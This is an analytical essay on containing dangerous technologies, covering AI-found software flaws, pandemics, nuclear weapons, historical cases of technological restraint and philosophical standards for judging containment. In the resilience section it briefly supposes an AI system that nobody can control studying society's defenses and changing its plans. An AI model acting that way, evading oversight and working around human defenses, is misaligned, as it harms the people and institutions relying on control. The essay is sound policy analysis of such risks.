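Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers find 9 flaws that defenders miss. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50 per cent, and falls back to 9 at 90 per cent. Better tools therefore make the program less safe before they make it safer. These figures assume that everyone installs the fixes. If half of all computers never install them, then at 90 per cent attackers can also use the 81 flaws that both sides found to attack those machines.

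Firefox is probably on the safer side of this curve. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla has a paid security team and can update most of its users automatically, but many other open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. According to Aspen Digital, a technology program of the Aspen Institute, Anthropic told the maintainers of open-source projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75 by 22 May. Some of the reports were only weeks old, so the unpatched flaws were not necessarily a sign of neglect, but several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

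### Pandemics and nuclear weapons

Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than patches. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. About half the world's people had completed a first course by the end of 2021. Manufacturers cannot make a vaccine against a new pathogen until they know what it is, so most of this work can't happen during the buffer.

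CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a virus. Even this would be too slow by itself. If cases doubled every three days, one case could become 8.6 billion in 99 days, more than the world's population, though in practice the spread would slow as people became immune or stayed at home. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become only 32 in 100 days.

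Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop in this way, before most of them need a vaccine. Filters clean indoor air, and pocket testers warn people when to put on a mask. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and clean air prevents half of those infections. If 60 per cent of people then follow the rules, and doing so prevents 60 per cent of the infections they would pass on, the average becomes

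3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

Each case now leads to fewer than one new case, so the outbreak dies out. A virus twice as contagious would infect 1.92 people per case and keep spreading. Clean air is still a very good investment, because it works against ordinary flu and airborne diseases nobody has identified yet. But an engineered pathogen might spread some other way, or infect people for weeks before anyone noticed.

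Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where defense has not kept up with attack. If a missile shield stopped 90 per cent of warheads, about 10 out of 100 would still reach their targets, and the chance of stopping all 100 would be about 0.003 per cent. The attacker could also add warheads and decoys, often more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors.

Better missile defenses might be dangerous, because they could make a first strike look safe. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit theirs. Protecting the weapons instead, for example by putting them on submarines, did help, but it left civilians as exposed as before.

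Buterin told 80,000 Hours that strong defenses in some areas can make up for weak ones in others. That may be true of wars, where one side needs several things to go right. It doesn't help against an attack that can do enough damage by itself, since secure software won't stop a biological virus. In his 2023 essay, Buterin also takes encouragement from how societies dealt with smog, acid rain and ozone depletion, but they had years to solve those problems after they appeared.

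### Whether resilience is a kind of containment

Suleyman defines containment as the power to monitor, limit or shut down a technology, so resilience doesn't count. Filtering a city's air, for example, gives the city no more control over DNA synthesizers. But Gregory counts cars as a success for containment, and some of the rules that make cars tolerable, such as crash standards, reduce the damage when people drive badly.

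It is useful to distinguish withstanding a technology from controlling it, because a society can withstand a technology that it has lost all control over. A developer who trusts society's defenses may be more willing to publish a model's weights. Publication cannot be undone, whereas the defenses need funding every year and may not work against new uses of the model.

Resilience can also reduce the need for control. The surveillance system in the earlier example missed 8 plotters on average, which is far too many if any one of them could end civilization. If society could survive ten attacks, the same system would be enough to prevent collapse about 82 per cent of the time. People who dislike such surveillance therefore have a strong reason to fund vaccines and air filters.

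The case for adapting to dangerous technology is weakest when the danger is an AI system that nobody can control. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples of what society could adapt to. Toner is much less hopeful, because people have long experience with criminals getting better tools but no experience with machines more capable than people. Such a system could also study society's defenses and change its plans.

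### Delay that defenders can use

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. If they are right, that would rule out permanent nonproliferation, but not a short delay. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private at first and improving forecasts of their capabilities. In the patching example, lengthening the lag from four months to seven cut the share of exposed companies from 14 per cent to 3 per cent.

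Delaying a technology's release helps only if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to 13 large American companies before a wider release. According to a paper summary reproduced by Mediafax, those companies disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 per cent more than large non-Chinese firms, which are probably the fairer comparison. Disclosed flaws are also not always repaired. The 13 companies were among those best able to protect themselves, while a small hospital may need both the model and someone to install the fixes.

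Even a developer of open models can delay a release. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, tested it with selected security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but a typical company needs 43 days to install a critical patch.

Buterin found most compelling the criticism that superintelligence may arrive too soon for defensive technology alone to protect society. He would start with liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and the signatures could only authorize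 all the chips together.

Such a pause could add far more time than Z.ai's two weeks. But governments would have to get the mechanism into the chips well before an emergency, and it would give three institutions a power that fits badly with Buterin's dislike of central control. Because he would exempt consumer hardware, people could keep running the open models they had already downloaded, and defenders would still have to deal with those models during the pause.

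## What past cases of technological restraint show

Buterin's emergency pause, a treaty on superintelligence and a ban on a branch of virology all assume that people can hold back a technology that others badly want. Some people in the AI industry disagree. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley and argues that banning a technology only delays the inevitable.

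### The inevitability argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The ability to make a technology spreads, as knowledge leaks and costs fall.
2. If the technology is useful, someone with the ability always has an incentive to go ahead.
3. One defector is enough to make everyone else's restraint pointless.

Suppose 20 states could build a technology, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance per year of deciding to. The chance that at least one would build it within ten years would be 98 per cent. But states and laboratories influence one another. If all 20 held back because of a shared norm, and the norm had a 2 per cent chance per year of collapsing, the chance that at least one would build it within ten years would be only 18 per cent.

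The third premise is true of some technologies and false of others. Italians who voted against reactors still don't live near one, even though France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. By contrast, one country could cool the whole planet, and one released pathogen could kill people everywhere.

*Differential Technology Development* discusses a more careful version, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture". It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. The conjecture sets no deadline, so its defenders can describe any ban that still holds as a temporary delay. This makes it almost impossible to refute, and of little use to a government that needs to know whether a ban would last five years or a hundred.

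Predictions with a rough date are easier to check. According to Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability*, the magazine WIRED repeatedly said between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was coming, because a rogue laboratory or China would do it if Americans didn't. More than twenty years later, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned person.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint or delay. He sorts them by whether one actor decided alone, several actors coordinated, or outsiders imposed the restraint. He also gives each case his own rating for how strong the restraint was and how well it would carry over to advanced AI.

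His criteria are broad enough to include delays that nobody intended. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas's essay on the project, describes how English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage, and a Soviet committee canceled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

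The essay also says that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine. One reader objected that the real reason was poor batteries, which improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that the two explanations are connected, since people thought electric cars were feminine partly because the cars made shorter journeys and didn't need hand-cranking, and higher sales might have paid for better batteries. The first reader's explanation is more convincing, but the exchange shows that technical and social causes can be hard to separate.

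AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is more selective. It includes a case only if an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. A firm that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then study the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed studies, all by Jeffrey Heninger, and many unexamined candidates, including airships, fracking and using nuclear explosions in construction.

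A useful test for any of these cases is whether the actor would have gone ahead if nobody had objected. If the actor would have stopped anyway, because the technology didn't work or nobody wanted it, the case isn't one of restraint.

### Geoengineering

Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that by mid-century it would benefit the world by $1–10 trillion a year. No country has tried it, but no single actor would collect all those benefits. A large country might gain around $10 billion a year, and a coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees.

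Opponents of geoengineering have acted at three stages. Until 2006 scientists observed a taboo on even publishing papers about it, and only one or two appeared each year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, then broke the taboo, and the number rose to more than 50 in 2009. Outdoor experiments have remained very difficult because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, public agencies rarely fund research on it, and environmental groups campaign against proposed experiments. Governments seem unwilling to consider deployment, the last stage, until someone has done those experiments.

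AI Impacts concludes that preventing research can prevent use, and that one eminent scientist can break a taboo. Rick Korzekwa, summarizing the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, points out that opponents object to the technology because nobody has shown it to be safe, but nobody has shown this because opponents have blocked the research.

Technical doubt may explain part of this restraint. AI Impacts considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but many scientists disagree. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports a warning from over 40 experts, who thought geoengineering would almost certainly fail and would probably do dangerous harm. There is also little urgency yet, because the worst damage from warming is still to come. Korzekwa accepts that this could explain why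 nobody has deployed the technology, but not why there has been so little research. The lack of research is therefore better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment, but it may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) says that people increasingly present the technology as a possible emergency remedy.

### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares countries that made different choices about the same technology. This is better evidence than a single case because reactor physics is the same in France and Italy, so it can't explain why their choices differed.

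In the United States, local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and their success helped create national antinuclear organizations. These groups never defeated nuclear power in national politics, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

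To estimate what Americans gave up, AI Impacts starts from a cost of about $150 per megawatt-hour for nuclear electricity. Construction accounts for 80 per cent of this, and South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. At Korean prices, a megawatt-hour would cost

150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60

AI Impacts assumes that nuclear power could then be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Each year, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and, by reducing air pollution, about 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year but very little money. Cheap gas is therefore one reason, along with safety rules, that American companies have built so few reactors.

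Germany is a clearer case of restraint. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close working reactors whose electricity people were using. The last ones shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Stephen Jarvis and colleagues that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In return, Germany avoided waste and accident risks worth $0.2 billion a year.

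Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 per cent of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum.

AI Impacts concludes that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology. It also thinks small groups can block individual projects and build on that success, and that the public can react decisively to a disaster, though not always wisely. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima.

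Restraint can also reinforce itself. An industry normally learns to build more cheaply as it builds more, so a country that stops building reactors also stops learning. Skills can even disappear. Maas's *Technically Lost* describes how American engineers forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s. They succeeded, and countries can also reverse a decision to give up reactors, as Belgium did in 2025 when it repealed its law on phasing out nuclear power. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the industry's current revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for electricity.

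### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Korzekwa says such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner. AI Impacts estimates that not using these trials lost 100,000 to a million lives and $1–10 trillion. Researchers ran the first Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

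American research institutions have had to use ethics boards since 1974, partly because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. These boards have reason to be cautious, because people blame them if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but hardly anyone blames them for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Korzekwa is impressed that regulators with these incentives can hold back something worth many billions of dollars, and thinks similar boards for AI are worth considering.

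It is less clear that any company was strongly tempted to run a challenge trial. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine. Ordinary trials were also fast, because so many people were catching Covid. Pfizer's main trial began in July 2020 and produced its first results in November. Before starting a challenge trial, researchers would have had to prepare a strain of the virus and find a safe dose. The ethical objections therefore delayed challenge trials by a few months at most, and scientists had already used the method at least 60 times between 1970 and 2018.

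### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's cases include a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. According to Perrin, Japan then went back to the sword, partly because a gun let a peasant kill a trained samurai.

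Historians have corrected much of the story that Japan gave up guns under the Tokugawa shoguns. If the story were accurate, it would be one of the strongest cases of restraint on record, because guns had helped to win wars. The shoguns controlled gunmaking and registered guns in villages, but they did not impose a general ban. Regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai continued to study gunnery. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell shows that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild animals.

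The demand for better guns had also fallen. Apart from a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had no major wars for more than two centuries after 1615. When American warships arrived in 1853 and made foreign attack a serious danger, the Japanese quickly began to buy and make modern weapons. Japan is therefore a case of fairly successful gun control in a peaceful country.

Sandberg has similar doubts about another famous example, the Ottoman ban on printing. He says there is little evidence of a comprehensive ban, and that Europeans may have told the story to explain the empire's supposed backwardness. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, warns against dismissing awkward cases just because they come from premodern societies. That is sensible, but it doesn't apply to the Japanese case, which is doubtful because the usual account of it is wrong.

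### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The following year a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

People use He's case to support opposite conclusions. Sandberg mentions it when explaining the idea that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it. An article in The Guardian cites it as evidence of restraint, since the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans went to prison. Both are right, because the rules failed to prevent the first use but seem to have kept it from becoming common. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

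But the technique is also immature. He failed to reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and editing can damage other parts of the genome. Demand is limited too, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. Sandberg thinks the bans on human cloning succeeded simply because very few people wanted it.

The rules on editing will be harder to maintain if the technique becomes safe and offers parents something that screening cannot. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an American start-up, Preventive, had already raised $30 million from investors to study heritable editing.

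### What each case achieved

Few of these cases involve complete prevention.

| Case | Mechanism | Duration | Sense of containment | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Scientific taboo, lack of funding, campaigns | Papers: until 2006. Large outdoor tests: still continuing | Delay | Doubts that it works |
| Nuclear power, United States | Stricter and changing safety rules | Since the late 1970s | Delay and restricted use | Cheap natural gas |
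| Nuclear power, Germany | Government decision after a disaster | Decision in 2011, last closure in 2023 | Shutdown | Little |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Referendums after disasters | Since 1990 | Shutdown | Little |
| Covid challenge trials | Ethics boards | Months | Delay | Little profit for companies, time needed to prepare |
| Tokugawa firearms | Control of gunmaking, registration | About 250 years | Restricted access and use | Peace |
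| Gene-edited babies | Criminal law, condemnation by scientists | One known offender since 2018 | Restricted use | Immature technique, limited demand |

Germany and Italy shut down their nuclear power plants, even though abandoning a technology already in use is usually very hard. They could do so because other power plants and imports could replace the electricity.

### What chosen cases can show

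The German case alone refutes the claim that people never give up a useful technology. But neither collection shows how often restraint succeeds, because both began by looking for cases of it. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of equally tempting technologies, which nobody has counted. Suppose that 40 of Maas's 160 cases hold up under closer study. People would then have resisted half of these technologies if the total is 80, but 1 per cent if it is 4,000.

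Failures are also easy to find. Sandberg describes how Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please the dairy industry, and how the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. The encryption controls failed because people could copy code too easily.

Cases of restraint are also easy to miss in the historical record. Maas thinks his list may be too short, since an abandoned plan often leaves little trace. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who says that people see only the results of past decisions and wrongly assume there was no other path. Maas adds that when a state gives up a weapon because of its risks, later observers may misread the motive and conclude that the weapon would never have worked. The objection about electric cars concerns the opposite mistake,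 and it is unclear which is more common.

The best way to measure the rate would be to start with a list made before the outcomes were known. In *The Year 2000* (1967), for example, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A researcher could find out which never arrived, and why.

The count of nuclear weapons programs is closer to complete. Maas says states undertook or considered about 31 to 38. Only ten states are known to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal, so about 70 per cent of the programs ended without a bomb. This is impressive evidence that states can hold back, but it doesn't contradict the inevitability argument, because the bomb still exists.

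### How far the cases carry over to AI

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed was watertight. Training a frontier model requires large, visible infrastructure, but the incentives are strong and no single body is in charge. Running a downloaded copy doesn't require that infrastructure.

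The incentives to develop AI differ greatly from those in the historical cases. Maas says restraint was easier when a project took a long time, had uncertain results and produced nothing profitable along the way. No country or company was earning much from geoengineering, whereas AI companies already earn billions of dollars from models that are steps toward more powerful ones.

Norms may also have less influence on AI. The taboo on geoengineering worked in a small field at an early stage, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as villainous, as they would building an unauthorized nuclear reactor. But inspectors can recognize a reactor early in its construction, while a data center training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

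Limits on sales may not slow AI development as much as they slowed nuclear power. The nuclear industry had to build plants to learn how to build them better, but an AI company can learn a great deal by testing models that it never releases. A restriction on deployment could therefore have almost no effect on dangerous research.

Partial restraint is also less useful if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, because stopping nine projects out of ten might not be enough. By contrast, someone who worries about nuclear waste will probably think two plants are about twice as bad as one, as Korzekwa notes, so each canceled plant helps.

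The belief that AI is inevitable can weaken restraint. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* describes AI laboratories reasoning that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will. A laboratory that believes this has a reason to race, and its racing gives rivals a reason to believe the same. Cosmos Institute's reply to Mechanize objects that the idea of inevitability also excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies.

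AI also leaves less time to react. Germany closed its last reactor 12 years after deciding to, whereas open models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months. Restrictions on AI would have to begin before a disaster made them popular, or rely on rules and inspectors already in place when the disaster happened.

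## Whether a good outcome can be defined apart from the method

Italian voters gave up nuclear power in referendums, whereas the Tokugawa shoguns controlled guns by decree. Anyone who judges containment only by its results can count both as successes. Others will also ask who decided and whether the people affected could have refused. The method is also at issue for AI and engineered biology, because some methods that might work, such as watching everyone or letting one state rule the rest, would leave a world few people want to live in.

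### A cake, a trial and a bet

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three ways in which a procedure can relate to a right outcome.

Suppose several people want to divide a cake equally. If one of them cuts it and takes the last piece, he will cut equal pieces, since otherwise the others will leave him the smallest. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because people can define a fair division independently of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce one. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, in matters of practical importance.

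The criterion for a good outcome in a criminal trial is independent of the procedure. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. But the procedure is imperfect because no rules of evidence can guarantee this, and an innocent person may go to prison even if everyone in court behaves properly.

A series of fair bets is a pure procedure. Nobody can say in advance how much money each gambler should end up with. If they all play voluntarily, nobody cheats and each bet has an expected gain of zero, the final distribution is fair whatever it is.

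Preventing a catastrophe is most like a trial, because people can define the outcome they want without mentioning a method, but no method is sure to produce it. They can say, for example, that they want to avoid a pandemic that kills a billion people. A society can also make two kinds of mistake, as a court can. It can ban a harmless technology, which is like convicting an innocent person, or permit a dangerous one, which is like acquitting a guilty person. Courts traditionally would rather let the guilty go free than punish the innocent. With a technology that could kill everyone, it may be wiser to risk banning something harmless than to risk permitting something dangerous.

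The cake procedure works because the person cutting loses out if the division is unfair. Developers of a dangerous technology would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, but if things go well they collect far more of the profit than others do. Their self-interest therefore doesn't lead them to divide risk and benefit fairly.

Sharing out the benefits is more like the bet. Many ways of deciding which firms get licenses or which countries get the first data centers would be acceptable, and it is hard to single out one as correct in advance. But Rawls accepts the results of a fair social system only "within a certain range", and a fair procedure for distributing licenses could still issue too many.

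### Judging the outcome first

The case for defining a good outcome independently of the method goes roughly as follows.

1. The aim of containment is a state of the world, with a certain risk of catastrophe, certain people having access to the technology, and certain benefits from it.
2. Different methods can lead to the same state.
3. People can therefore describe that state without mentioning how anyone reached it.
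4. So they can first decide which states are good, and then choose the method most likely to produce one at an acceptable cost.

Defining a good outcome apart from the method is a sensible way to compare policies. Without a common standard, nobody could say that a treaty had failed where export controls had succeeded. And if the standard depended entirely on procedure, a properly negotiated treaty would count as a success even if it failed to prevent a pandemic.

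But the third step does not show that the description includes everything that matters. A stolen house can have the same rooms as one its owner paid for. The fourth step also assumes that how people reached a state makes no difference to how good it is.

Bostrom comes close to separating the outcome from the method in one passage. He says that the capacity his hypothesis calls for need not include stabilizing the world "using only fully legitimate means". In theory, the hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He is describing what follows from the hypothesis alone, not recommending it, and he adds that legitimate means may be attractive for other reasons. This leaves open whether those reasons are part of what makes the outcome good.

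### Three worlds with the same risk

In each of three hypothetical worlds, 20 organizations are allowed to train frontier models, everyone can get the medicines those models help discover, and the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100,000.

In the first world, governments negotiated these limits and their parliaments ratified them. In the second, a superpower threatened to bomb any country that exceeded them. In the third, an intelligence agency secretly corrupts every training run above the limit, and scientists wrongly believe that larger models do not work.

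Someone who looks only at risk, access and benefit has to rate the three worlds equally. Most people would surely prefer the first, partly because they expect it to last longer. Suppose that in any year the treaty has a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing, the superpower has a 2 per cent chance of losing its dominance, and the secret has a 5 per cent chance of getting out. The chance that the limits are still in place after 50 years is then 78 per cent in the first world, 36 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who trusts superpowers more than treaties could reverse the order.

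If this were the only reason, the argument for independence would survive, because future risk is part of the outcome. A fairer test supposes that all three worlds are equally safe forever. They would still differ in who has power and what people know. The superpower can use its bombers to demand other things, such as trade concessions. In the third of these worlds, scientists are wasting their careers on a false theory.

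These are also facts about the worlds as they are now, so someone who defines a good outcome apart from the method can add them to the description and still judge the outcome without asking about its history. Many complaints about a method are really objections that its results have been described incompletely.

How an outcome came about seems, by itself, to matter less than one might expect. American officials wrote most of Japan's constitution during the occupation after the Second World War, and it came into force in 1947. Japan regained independence in 1952 and could legally amend the constitution, but left the text unchanged for its first 75 years. An imposed rule can become acceptable if the people who live under it later have a real chance to change it.

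How an outcome came about matters more for benefits. Suppose the superpower gave all 20 licenses to its own companies, and that the same companies would have won a fair auction. The companies that never had a chance to bid would still have grounds to complain, even though they would have lost, because, as Rawls points out, a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. Otherwise, a thief could defend almost any distribution of money by saying that it might have come from honest gambling.

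### What the method leaves behind

The power used to contain a technology usually outlasts the danger. This can cause lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Such a government might never allow the experiments that would show people an alternative.

Lock-in also preserves ordinary mistakes. Suppose a world authority sets a limit on some technology and has a 30 per cent chance of getting it badly wrong. If nobody can change the limit, the chance that it is wrong stays at 30 per cent. Now suppose people review the limit every ten years, and each review has a 50 per cent chance of correcting a bad limit and a 5 per cent chance of spoiling a good one. After 50 years, the chance that the limit is wrong has fallen to just under 10 per cent.

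But this assumes that people survive long enough to correct their mistakes. If a limit is right and dropping it once would kill everyone, the same five reviews would carry a 23 per cent risk of extinction. It is therefore best to make some rules very hard to change, while keeping it easy to replace the people who enforce them.

Another objection concerns people nobody has harmed. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, whether or not that person ever does. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but still has to keep the master in a good mood. In Pettit's view, interference is not arbitrary if the people subject to it can force it to serve their interests.

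In the second world, other countries are in the slave's position. They are safe and well supplied with medicine, but only as long as the superpower wishes. In the third, people cannot even try to win the agency's favor, because they don't know that it controls their research.

Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of people could always band together against an individual, so nobody can be entirely free of domination. That is a good reason to treat domination as a matter of degree. A superpower can act against other countries tomorrow, while a crowd would first have to organize, so the superpower dominates far more.

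Pettit's idea also supports containment. If a private company could release a pathogen or an uncontrollable AI system and no one could stop it, everyone else would depend on its good judgment. In a world with no strong authority, many small actors would then hold this kind of power over one another, each able to destroy the others.

### Disagreement about acceptable risk

People who agree on every fact about a technology may still disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone dying of cancer might accept a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in return for an earlier cure, while a healthy parent of young children might refuse, and neither is obviously unreasonable. In a trial, by contrast, the prosecution and the defense agree on what a correct verdict is, even if they disagree about the facts.

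A superpower that imposes its own limit is therefore choosing between these people, even if it claims to apply a neutral standard. If they can't agree on an answer, they need a fair way to decide. The level of risk they end up with is then somewhat like the result of a bet, in that its fairness depends on how it was reached.

If 60 per cent of the world's adults voted, after an honest debate, to switch on a machine that then killed everyone, the vote would not make the outcome right. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, cites a Roman legal maxim that people who have consented to something cannot claim damages for it. The maxim doesn't apply to the other 40 per cent, or to children, who had no vote. A fair procedure is also supposed to let the losers try again later, and extinction makes that impossible.

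If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would die out without anyone being killed, and some philosophers would see nothing wrong with that. This case has little to do with containment, which deals with technologies that kill people who want to live.

### Six candidate standards

If some outcomes are wrong however people reach them, a definition of success has to specify which ones. The table shows how the three worlds would rate under six possible standards, and what each standard might wrongly count as a success.

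| Standard | Treaty | Superpower | Secret sabotage | Bad outcome it could approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Passes | Passes | Passes | Permanent tyranny |
| Reversibility | Passes if members can amend it | Only the superpower can reverse it | Only the agency can reverse it | People repeatedly dropping sensible rules |
| Non-domination | Passes if no member controls it | Fails | Fails | Free and equal people dying in an accident |
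| Shared benefit | Passes | Passes | Passes | Comfortable people with no political rights |
| Consent | Passes if members could really refuse | Fails | Fails | Everyone agreeing to a reckless gamble |
| "Reflects our values" | Depends on whose values | Depends on whose values | Depends on whose values | A majority persecuting a minority |

Survival is the easiest standard to state without mentioning a method, but it is much too weak by itself. Bostrom also describes a stricter version of his hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's future potential as well as extinction. Requiring that humanity avoid existential catastrophe would rule out many permanent tyrannies, but people would have to agree on what humanity's potential is. They might disagree, for example, about whether a government that banned genetic enhancement forever was protecting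 human nature or crippling it.

**Reversibility** keeps options open, so it appeals to people who are unsure about the other standards, but it doesn't specify who may reverse a decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, which protects each member's independence but weakens the treaty. The standard also needs to specify what should be reversible. Nielsen wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal values and institutions without "irreversibly exposing us to catastrophic danger". This is more precise because it rules out irreversible exposure to disaster but allows other lasting commitments.

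Nielsen's aim also depends partly on method, because liberal institutions include elections and courts, which are ways of making decisions. A society that achieved a liberal outcome would lose it by letting a dictator take over, however good the dictator's decisions were. **Non-domination** also depends partly on method, because it describes the present state of a society but requires that people have some control over its future decisions.

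Rawls thinks one can measure a shared benefit and then judge its distribution when people are dividing goods that none of them produced. When they have produced the goods together, he says, the question of which distribution is better has no answer in the abstract, because what people are owed depends on the rules they worked under and what they did. For example, a country that gave up its own laboratories in return for a promise of medicine has a stronger claim to the medicine than one that gave up nothing.

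Sharing the benefits does not fully answer the complaints of people who have lost access. Rawls argues that if a society closes some positions to certain groups, those groups can justly complain even if the arrangement makes them richer, because they lose the chance to do skilled work that develops their abilities. He is writing about jobs within one society, but a scientist whose country has no right to do frontier research might make a similar complaint, however generously other countries share their discoveries. A safety rule is easier to defend if it excludes people for how they run their laboratories rather than for where they were born.

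Consent is a fact about how an arrangement came about, so an outcome defined without reference to method cannot include it. Some would reply that an arrangement is good if people would have agreed to it. Rawls uses an imaginary agreement to choose general principles of justice, but he doesn't think an imaginary procedure can make a particular distribution fair.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) rejects the view that the actual consent of states makes an international body legitimate. A dictator who has no right to speak for his people cannot give that right to an international body by signing a treaty. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto.

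The consent of democracies counts for more, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate without it, but they don't think it is enough. A weak state may join only because staying out would hurt it too much, as with the World Trade Organization. Democracies also answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners. The treaty in the first world may therefore be less fair than it looks. If the richest members threatened to withhold medicine from any country that refused to ratify it, the treaty would differ from the superpower's threats only in degree.

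### Whose values?

Suleyman's book, as P2P Foundation presents it, describes containment as keeping the ability to steer technology so that its impact "reflects our values" and helps humanity flourish. It adds that technology should not cause significant harms that outweigh its benefits. This goal is broader than survival and closer to what most people want.

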